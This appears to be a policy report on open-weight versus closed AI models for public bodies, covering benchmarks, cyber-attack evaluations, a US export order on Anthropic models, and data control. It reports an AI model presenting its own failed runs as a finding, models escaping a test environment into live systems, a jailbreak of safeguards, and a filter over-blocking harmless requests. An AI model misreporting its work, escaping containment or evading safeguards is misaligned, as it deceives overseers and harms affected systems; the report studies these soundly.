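Retraining can also damage abilities it wasn't meant to change. Thomson-1.0-Large lost four points in programming and six in a robustness test. A buyer who adapts a model for one department therefore has to retest it for every other department that uses it.

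Political neutrality scores may matter more to a ministry than the differences in legal skill. On the company's own test, Kimi K3 scored 33.5 per cent and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 31.3. But GLM-5.2, also Chinese, scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8, and retraining almost doubled Qwen's score. So a model's country of origin is a poor predictor of its political neutrality, and a buyer with enough engineers can largely correct a biased model.

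A model's general ranking also does not predict how well it will do a particular job. Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2 at mathematics and programming, but on legal questions from real users it scored 61.4 per cent, against 87.3 for GLM-5.2 and 85.4 for Claude Opus 4.8.

All these figures come from a developer that chose the tests and had an interest in the result. The comparison also omits Anthropic's Fable models, which were more advanced than Opus 4.8 and went back on sale abroad in July. The loss in performance may therefore have been greater than the table shows when measured against the best closed model a law firm could rent that summer.

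Local training seems to improve a model over its earlier version more reliably than it puts the model ahead of the frontier, though people often expect local models to lead in languages that the largest developers neglect. Results from Lisbon give that expectation some support. Gervásio scored slightly better than the Llama models it was built on, but it matched a commercial service only when it had the official pages. Thomson-1.0-Large gained less than a point in languages and stayed five points behind Claude Opus 4.8, while the retrained small model lost a point. The local advantage is more likely to come from documents that a foreign developer doesn't have.

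The legal results may not apply to hospitals and banks. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that the model scored 27 per cent on a test of banking tasks, 15 points more than its predecessor. Closed models may also do badly on this test, so the score does not show how much performance a bank would lose by choosing an open model. Still, it means that a model that can summarise a bank's contracts may fail at most of its service desk's work.

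### Long jobs done by agents

A model working as an agent may take hundreds of actions to produce a spreadsheet, a report or a change to a program. GDPval-AA tests this kind of work with assignments from real occupations, allowing up to 250 turns on each. A panel of frontier models judges the results, and the ratings work like those in chess, with human performance fixed at 1000. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 reached 1524, which Artificial Analysis describes as in line with closed models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that April. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 1328.

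The usual formula for such ratings turns a difference into an expected share of wins:

share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

By this formula, the judges would prefer GLM-5.2's work 76 per cent of the time over DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 95 per cent over the human baseline. The second figure can't be taken at face value, since it would imply that employers could already hand over most office work to a model that anyone can download.

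Researchers at Epoch AI tested that idea on their own jobs. They gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, with roughly the context, workspace and accounts a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt and no help. Staff marked the results against the requirements they set for colleagues. The two best models, both closed, were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that they met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and that a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that open-weight models did poorly even on well-defined tasks. The closed models did best on these tasks, which included programming and data analysis.

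The conclusion held for the next generation of models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in November and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

The two kinds of test give different results partly because they measure different things. A judge can prefer one report to another even when neither is good enough to send to a minister. GDPval-AA also uses AI models as judges, and they may reward a polished document and miss a bad assumption in it. Epoch's method is closer to measuring what an employer needs to know, although 11 tasks from one research office cannot give a precise figure. A buyer may therefore find that two models with nearly equal scores from AI judges differ in how much usable work they produce.

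Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its main index in October 2026. The size of the gap varies widely across the tests it kept or added. At one end, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the closed models on command-line work. At the other, on a set of 70 scientific research tasks, the best open-weight model succeeded 13 per cent of the time and most managed less than 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 20 per cent for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

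Part of the spread comes from the scoring. A model passes a scientific task only if it passes every check, so one that gets most of an analysis right gets no credit. This is strict, but a public health institute would also have to reject infection figures if one step in the analysis was wrong. A ministry that wants help moving and renaming files is much better placed to use an open-weight model.

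A buyer on a tight budget could still rent a closed model far ahead of anything it could download. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the index at $1.27 a task, while the best downloadable models scored 32. Running Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort would lose most of that lead, because its score falls from 58 to 35, at $0.98 a task.

Cloutier and colleagues make the best practical case for open-weight models. In August 2026 they judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had pushed Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. Customers had paid for work that models released months earlier could do. If that work covers most of an agency's needs, newer closed models may not be worth much more to it, even if they are much better.

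### Solved tasks, long tasks and unchecked ones

The penalty for using a controllable model on a given task is largest in the months after frontier models learn to do it and before controllable models can do it too. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that job. Once an open-weight model is equally dependable at making these charts, Epoch could switch to it and lose almost nothing, even if that model is still much weaker on harder work.

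When both models fail a task, an employer can't hand the job over to the stronger one either. Staff will spend less time repairing its draft, which can still be worth a lot, but the benefit is smaller than someone would expect from the scores if they assumed the model could do the work alone.

Long jobs extend the middle period, because small differences multiply. In the earlier example of a job with twenty steps, success rates of 98 and 95 per cent per step led to 67 and 36 per cent of jobs finished correctly. That calculation assumed that nobody catches a slip. With a check after each step, it becomes:

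share of jobs finished correctly = (1 − error rate × share of errors missed)^steps

Suppose the check catches four errors in five and somebody corrects them. Then 92 per cent of the better model's jobs end up correct, against 82 per cent of the weaker one's, and the gap falls from 31 points to ten. This approach suits program code, because automatic tests can do much of the checking, but not advice to a patient, where the only adequate check may be for a clinician to read all of it.

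The check has to be independent of the model's own assessment of its work. In Epoch's trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment and set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues, who were marking the work as experts, caught the mistake, but the report would have looked complete to anybody who did not know the subject.

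How an organisation checks its output also affects who bears the penalty of a weaker model. In the benefits office from earlier, the weaker model produces 30 more wrong letters a day. If clerks read every letter and catch four errors in five, six of those extra mistakes reach claimants, and most of the penalty is staff time. If nobody reads the letters, the office saves that time, but all 30 reach claimants. A weaker model is therefore hardest to justify where nobody checks the output, even when each task is easy.

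### A simulated attack on a company network

Cyber security combines long jobs with an opponent looking for mistakes. The best-documented comparison is the test of Kimi K3 mentioned earlier, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model came out, and updated it in August.

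The main exercise uses a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model initial access to the network and a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Most capable US models (closed) | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 |

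The same compounding helps explain why the last column differs so much. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure. A model that completes 10 per cent of runs would then succeed at each step about 93 per cent of the time, and one that completes 65 per cent would succeed about 98.7 per cent of the time. A difference of less than six points per step would be enough to produce a difference of 55 points in completed attacks.

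The real steps can't be equally hard. If they were, the two kinds of model would reach steps 12 and 26 on average, but both got further, so failures must be more common towards the end. AISI saw this in an earlier test, in which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A comparison of the two on only the first third of the job would have shown no difference. Buyers should therefore test agents on whole jobs rather than short demonstrations.

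A second test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

These results are imprecise, because one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the two institutes could run, and the model's overall cyber rating is based only on the 41 flaws. The simulated network has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms and contains an attack route that its designers deliberately included. A completed attack therefore shows that a model can break into a small, weakly defended system once it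 has a foothold.

The institutes also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. A hospital that wants to test its own network could find that a rented model refuses part of the work, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the institutes' tests. For a defender without special access, the usable gap may be considerably smaller than the measured gap of 28.5 steps against 17. Attackers who download Kimi K3 can use it just as freely.

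On cyber tasks, open-weight models trail closed ones by about as many months as they do on general tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July 2026, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months based on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of those scores come from only a few tests.

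AISI's study also separates short tasks from long ones. On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was seven months older. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the narrow tasks and nearly seven on the network. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Still, both models were further behind on the long task, as expected from the arithmetic above.

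### Does an older model leave defenders exposed?

These tests all measure attacking skills, but defenders use many of the same skills to find weaknesses before attackers do. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. If a country's defenders lose access to the newest models while its enemies use them, the country is like an underfunded office with obsolete computers, facing stronger attacks and unable to adopt the defences that would match them.

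In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. On the defensive side, Woodward and Rogoyski cite security companies that have cut the time to investigate an incident from hours to minutes.

According to AISI, the lag gives defenders who can use closed models several months to find and repair weaknesses before an open-weight model catches up and anyone can download the same dangerous ability without safeguards. An organisation that relies only on open-weight models gets no head start, because attackers can download the same model on the same day.

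Woodward and Rogoyski themselves give considerable weight to the counterargument that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failures such as missing updates, default passwords and services left open to the internet. In the campaigns they review, AI let attackers exploit more of these weaknesses, and do so faster, but did not get them into well-maintained systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also found in March 2026 that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A hospital with unpatched machines would gain more from patching them than from using a model six months newer.

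An older model can also be good enough to help. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. One critic, Papadatos, calls that overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. Hugging Face also employs far more AI engineers than a hospital, and its business depends on open models. Its experience shows that an open-weight model can be useful against stronger ones, but a typical public body might not be able to use one as effectively.

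Events in October weakened the reply about basics. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Users who installed every update the day it arrived would still have been exposed until then. In the same month, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling it "Black October".

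Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers whether this is the disaster some had predicted. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that GLM-5.3 matched the abilities that made Claude Mythos Preview alarming in April, and that little public harm had followed its release. After the October disclosures, Lambert largely kept to that view, but admitted to being nervous about it and regretted calling the outcome "fine". One reason for keeping to it is that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for instance, an attacker would still need victims to visit a prepared website.

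In the Firefox case, a hospital with the newest closed model would have been just as exposed as one with GLM-5.3, because neither could make the browser's developer deliver the fix sooner. The developer, though, could have used a better model to find the flaw earlier or test the repair faster. The argument for frontier access is therefore strongest for software makers, national cyber agencies and large banks that examine their own code. An ordinary hospital or town council can probably sort alerts and track missing updates with a six-month-old model that runs reliably, provided its software suppliers are not equally far behind.

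## How likely is it that a foreign supplier will be cut off?

Buyers outside the United States will probably get some of the strongest American models late, or not at all. Buyers have suddenly lost access to frontier models already on sale once, in June 2026, when two models were unavailable for 19 days. No allied country has ever lost all American models at once, so buyers have to judge that risk from politics rather than past cases.

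### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cyber security programme. Late in the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. That evening, it told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that both models were going offline.

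Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the order. News Times (2026) carries a report by Bloomberg News, which saw a copy of the letter. Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The order also covered "deemed exports", which means giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States. It therefore applied to a Canadian nurse in a Boston hospital and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, as well as to a French ministry.

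Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. Buying from a domestic supplier therefore does not protect a buyer against an order from its own government if the supplier keeps the weights.

The US government restored access in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American institutions. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, the department dropped the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services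 the next day. Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible", and was still negotiating with the government over access for Glasswing partners abroad.

The order applied export law more broadly than the department had before. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Three of its published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had led the industry to believe that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, but a court may never rule on its legality now that it is no longer in force.

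The order's doubtful legality did not help customers in June, because Anthropic obeyed it the same evening despite disagreeing with it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest suspension orders in court, but such promises are more useful against a long ban than a short one.

### Why the Commerce Department acted

Officials and reporters have given several accounts of the cause. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that a committee member asked him about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the story, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said the order had not needed review by other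 departments.

Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model it tried could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, foreigners could still get these capabilities from other models after the ban.

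A different concern was China. Semafor reported that officials thought Mythos had gone to partners with close Chinese links, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This would explain why the 26 June exemption used a list of names and why, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes, Lutnick discussed the risk of diversion in his letter. It does not explain why the department also stopped Fable 5, which was on general sale.

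The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Some commentators therefore suspect retaliation. But a feud with Anthropic can't explain why OpenAI, which had signed a Pentagon contract during the dispute, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners on 26 June at the government's request.

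These explanations may all be partly true, but they imply different precautions. If the quarrel was decisive, a contract with a second American developer removes most of the risk. If Chinese links were decisive, the risk depends on the buyer's own country and business partners. If the model's cyber ability was the cause, any American developer's newest model could be cut off next. Given how GPT-5.6 was treated, the last explanation is the safest one to plan on. In that case, a second American supplier helps only if the buyer can fall back on an older model.

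### What customers lost

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so a hospital that tests each model before clinical use would not have finished testing it, let alone depended on it. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which tied with the best open-weight models on legal work.

The customers most at risk were those whose software switched to the newest model automatically, or who had already built Fable 5 into internal tools. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for such companies, advised them to look for hidden routes to the two models and block or redirect those routes. It also warned that, before moving to Opus 4.8, they might need to check again that they were complying with customer contracts, data rules and validation procedures. A regulated firm may therefore be unable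 to use a substitute for days, even if one is available within minutes.

Glasswing partners lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. Those on the American list waited two weeks to regain it, and foreign partners waited longer. After weeks of negotiation, the European Union won an offer of access in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

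Anthropic also added a filter to Fable 5 before it came back, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. Some programmers therefore still had slightly weaker performance after the ban ended, because of a change that a self-hosting buyer could have refused.

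### Review before release

The government kept its new power when it lifted the ban. To get the ban lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on rules for future models and report malicious activity. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Lutnick wrote that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

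An executive order signed by President Trump on 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for reviewing models before release. It invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release, and to agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would get them early. The order expressly ruled out a licensing system. In an early test of the process, OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6, launched the model to a small group on 26 June and got the go-ahead for a broad release by 8 July, a delay of 12 days.

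In August, the administration completed a fuller framework but decided not to publish it. According to Fortune (2026), the public and much of the industry do not know which models it covers, what thresholds apply or who the trusted partners are. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered and may keep the tests for coverage secret.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary only in name. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, but Kessler's testimony supports its point. When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The think tank concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos in much the same way.

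The review makes it less likely that a foreign customer will suddenly lose access to a model, because officials who have examined it for a month have less reason to withdraw it three days after launch. But the customer may wait longer for the model and cannot find out in advance whether it would count as a trusted partner. The government can also change a country's standing immediately. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, effective on the day of publication. The rule covers chips, not models, and exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements.

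### Models that come late, or only to some

Before 2026, European buyers were more likely to wait for a model than to lose access to one. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these models, 11 per cent reached the EU later than the US or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7 per cent.

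The delays rarely affected the best model of the day. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, and only for the web application of Claude 3 Opus. Developers in the EU could build on the model from the same day as Americans, so a hospital whose software called it directly would have faced no delay. Meta's releases were the most affected, with about 26 per cent late or missing in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

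GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Another nine had causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data, and it held up image, sound and video features more than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, though the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the study period ended.

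These attributions depend on public sources, and a company has reason to blame regulators when its product isn't ready. But with four cases out of five attributed mainly to regulation, quite a few attributions could be wrong and regulation would still be the main cause in most cases.

Most of these delays therefore came from European law. A sovereign model would do little to prevent them, since a European developer has to obey the same data protection law. Open weights don't always avoid the problem either. Meta's licence for Llama 4, which it released in 2025, gives companies based in the EU no right to use the family's multimodal models.

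Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It did find models that developers gave only to selected organisations, such as Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. It concludes that American security policy may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

Access to Mythos Preview spread in stages after April. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported on 16 April that British financial institutions were next. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere lobbied for access or at least a briefing, and Anthropic later planned to extend the model to more than 15 countries, according to FT Chinese's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. OpenAI has kept making separate cyber versions of its models, most recently GPT-6 Cyber (Riley,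 *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026).

A bank that is not on the list of organisations given access to a model cannot suffer an outage, because it has no access to lose. It still misses the head start that defenders on the list get, which an open-weight model cannot supply. This kind of denial is already routine.

### An email account in The Hague

American sanctions can cut a single person off from a service. In February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions over the International Criminal Court's actions against the United States and Israel, and the government put the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list. American companies generally may not provide services to a person on that list. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

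Microsoft disputes this. It says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. The two sides disagree about who cut Khan off, but the common claim that "Microsoft shut down the court's email" is not a fair description, because the rest of the court kept its service. Nobody disputes that a senior official of an international body in an allied country lost a work account after Washington imposed sanctions.

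A US order led to Khan losing his account at a foreign public institution, whether Microsoft closed it or the prospect of penalties led the court to close it to protect its contract. The precedent is narrow because it concerns one named person and an institution that Washington openly opposes. A regional hospital has little reason to expect the same treatment, but a court, a tax authority investigating American companies or a body that enforces its own sanctions has more reason to take the case seriously.

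### How control of a hub becomes pressure

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why states can do this. A few hubs tend to carry most of the traffic in trade and communication networks, because a new member gains most by joining the hub that everybody else already uses, and large hubs are often cheaper to run. The companies that run these hubs usually want only to make money, but they are subject to the law of some state, and that state can use the hub in two ways. It can collect information that passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

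Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American pressure and a European regulation, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and most of them could not return until 2016.

To have this power, a state needs both a hub on its territory and laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator obey. For the June order, the Commerce Department needed only a private letter to one company, without a new law, a vote or agreement from other departments. Frontier AI also fits the rest of the account, because training costs so much that there are few developers, and the leading closed ones are American.

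The fit is weaker in other respects. Iranian banks had no substitute for SWIFT that worked nearly as well, whereas a customer who loses a frontier model can download one that is perhaps six to ten months behind. The size of that lag roughly limits how much pressure a cut-off can put on buyers who are willing and able to run Chinese models. There is also no public evidence that Washington demanded anything from foreign governments in June, when they lost access to the models as a side effect of its restrictions on an American company.

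Pressure could come later through the list of trusted partners. Chatham House reports that governments tried to negotiate such a scheme at the G7 summit in June. Once a country's access depends on being on a list, officials can bargain over its place along with tariffs or defence spending, without switching off a model.

Farrell and Newman also recognise that using a chokepoint gives others a reason to build around it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the June order had this effect immediately. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and the Japanese developer Sakana soon offered frontier ability "without the risk of export controls".

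Such a model takes too long to train for the order to explain why it was built, though the order can explain the advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that Chinese open-weight models had reached about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. That share was under 2 per cent in late 2024, but it grew mostly before any ban and probably owes more to price than to bans. They are still right about the broader point that a government that cuts off foreign customers hurts its own exporters and has to expect some customers to leave for good.

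### What one order says about the next

Those who take the June order as a serious warning stress that good relations with Washington made no difference. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. The order came without notice at 11:21 on a Friday night, Paris time, so many European customers would have learned of it on Saturday. Lutnick gave no specific reason, so customers could not have predicted the order or removed its cause. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and foreign customers had no part in the talks that decided when they would regain access.

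The more relaxed view rests on the order's limited effect. Two models went offline for less than three weeks, while the model that had recently been Anthropic's best publicly available one kept working. The ban also hurt the United States. It threatened the sales and planned share listing of Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, and it locked the company's foreign engineers out of their own product. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Hiru News, warned that China was more likely to catch up the longer American companies had no system for releasing models widely. Such harm gives a government good reason to settle quickly, as the United States did here.

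But the department could have foreseen those costs just as easily on 12 June, and it went ahead with the ban anyway. The costs are therefore better evidence that a similar ban would be short than that it would not happen.

A single event says very little about yearly probability. Counting from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, there has been one such order in about three and three-quarter years, or 0.27 a year. If orders arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is:

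yearly probability = 1 − e^(−orders per year)

This gives a yearly probability of 23 per cent. But the usual 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from 0.007 to 1.5 orders a year, so the probability could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to 77 per cent. The starting date matters nearly as much. Counting from June 2020, when OpenAI first opened GPT-3 to outside developers, lowers the central figure to 14 per cent. Counting from April 2026, when Mythos Preview convinced officials that models could be dangerous hacking tools, raises it to 78 per cent.

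The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. Models have become much better at cyber attacks, which makes officials more likely to intervene, and review before release lets them do so earlier and more easily. The record shows that such an order is a practical possibility, contrary to what many buyers believed until June, but it is not enough to tell whether the annual risk is 5 per cent or 40 per cent.

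These are also probabilities that at least one frontier model will be withdrawn, so the risk to a particular buyer is lower. A bank that used Opus 4.8 or an OpenAI model in June was unaffected. A buyer that waited a few months before adopting each new model would have avoided that ban, and would still have been less far behind the frontier than most open-weight models are.

How long a ban would last is just as uncertain. If a ban is equally likely to end on any given day, however long it has already lasted, then one ban of 19 days is compatible with an average length anywhere between 5 days and about two years. The case for expecting short bans therefore depends on the commercial argument rather than on that one ban. The commercial argument applies to orders that hurt American companies for little gain, and it is weaker when a government believes it is in a serious conflict.

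### How a broken alliance would differ

In a serious break between the United States and an ally, Washington would be trying to hurt or pressure the other country and might accept losses to American companies. The nearest precedents are sanctions against adversaries. Iranian banks were excluded from SWIFT for nearly four years, about 70 times as long as the June ban lasted. No allied country has faced anything similar over AI, so the right-hand column below is a scenario and not a forecast.

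| | The June 2026 order | A cut-off after a broken alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Two new models from one developer | Possibly every closed American model, old and new |
| Customers affected | Everyone, including Americans | One country or group of countries |
| Use of a second American supplier | Worked | Would probably fail too |
| Cloud platforms, updates and chips | Unaffected | Possibly restricted as well |
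| Who pushes for a reversal | A powerful American company and its American customers | Mainly the country that lost access |
| Likely length | Weeks | Months or years |

The row on reversal may matter most. Because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, the June order also took Fable 5 away from Americans, which gave Washington a reason to end the order quickly. A developer that can now verify nationality, or block a country's organisations by contract and billing address, could obey a narrower order without inconveniencing anyone at home, and foreign customers would then have fewer allies in Washington.

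A long cut-off is probably much less likely in any one year than another brief order, but the June events are almost no help in estimating how much less likely. That depends on elections, wars and trade disputes, and forecasters will disagree by a factor of ten. A buyer should therefore not apply an estimate for brief orders to a long cut-off, or assume that both would last 19 days.

The two risks also call for different precautions. A ministry worried about a repeat of what happened in June can keep an older model tested and ready, sign a second contract and still use the best closed model every day, so it doesn't have to accept weaker performance in normal times. To withstand a long cut-off by the United States, it needs either weights it already holds or a supplier beyond American reach, and in both cases the model must run on machines that nobody abroad can disable. It needs to arrange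 this beforehand, because in a dispute serious enough to end access to American models, many other organisations would be looking for the same chips and engineers in the same week, while the ministry's own workload was rising.

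## What does control of the model add to the protection of data?

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines puts its prompts beyond the reach of orders addressed to a foreign supplier. No contract with that supplier protects them quite as well. This protection comes mainly from controlling the machines, so a closed model on a disconnected local system offers nearly as much. Holding the weights adds control over the model's behaviour, because the buyer can freeze the model, re-examine it after a mistake and keep it if the supplier withdraws. Neither kind of control stops hackers, and an institution with poor security may lose more data by bringing the model in-house.

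### One patient record, several routes

Suppose a surgeon in Lyon asks a model to summarise a patient's record. If the hospital uses a closed model over the internet, the record is encrypted in transit, but the developer's machines decrypt it so the model can process it. The developer commonly keeps a copy for some weeks to check for misuse, unless the customer has negotiated otherwise.

A court can order a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a New York judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, and the duty lasted until late September. The order did not cover enterprise customers or those whose contracts ruled out storage. A hospital that rents a model should therefore ask for a contract that rules out storage, which is safer than one that promises quick deletion.

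| Option | Whose machines hold the readable record? | Who could receive an order to disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed foreign model, over the internet | The developer's, and often a cloud company's | Both companies |
| Closed foreign model, American-owned cloud in Europe | The cloud company's | The cloud company, through its American parent |
| Closed foreign model, locally owned and run cloud | The local operator's | The local operator |
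| Open-weight model, self-hosted | The hospital's | The hospital |
| Domestic company's hosted model | The company's, or those of a cloud it rents | The company and its cloud supplier |

French courts can demand the record whichever option the hospital chooses, but the choice affects whether another state can demand it too and whether the hospital would know about such a demand.

Keeping data in a private database does little to protect it if the model runs elsewhere. With retrieval, whoever runs the model receives every passage the software finds. Lu and colleagues describe how SkillsFuture Singapore, a government agency, uses a purchased model to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter while the data stays in a private database. They stress that the model also has to run inside the controlled environment.

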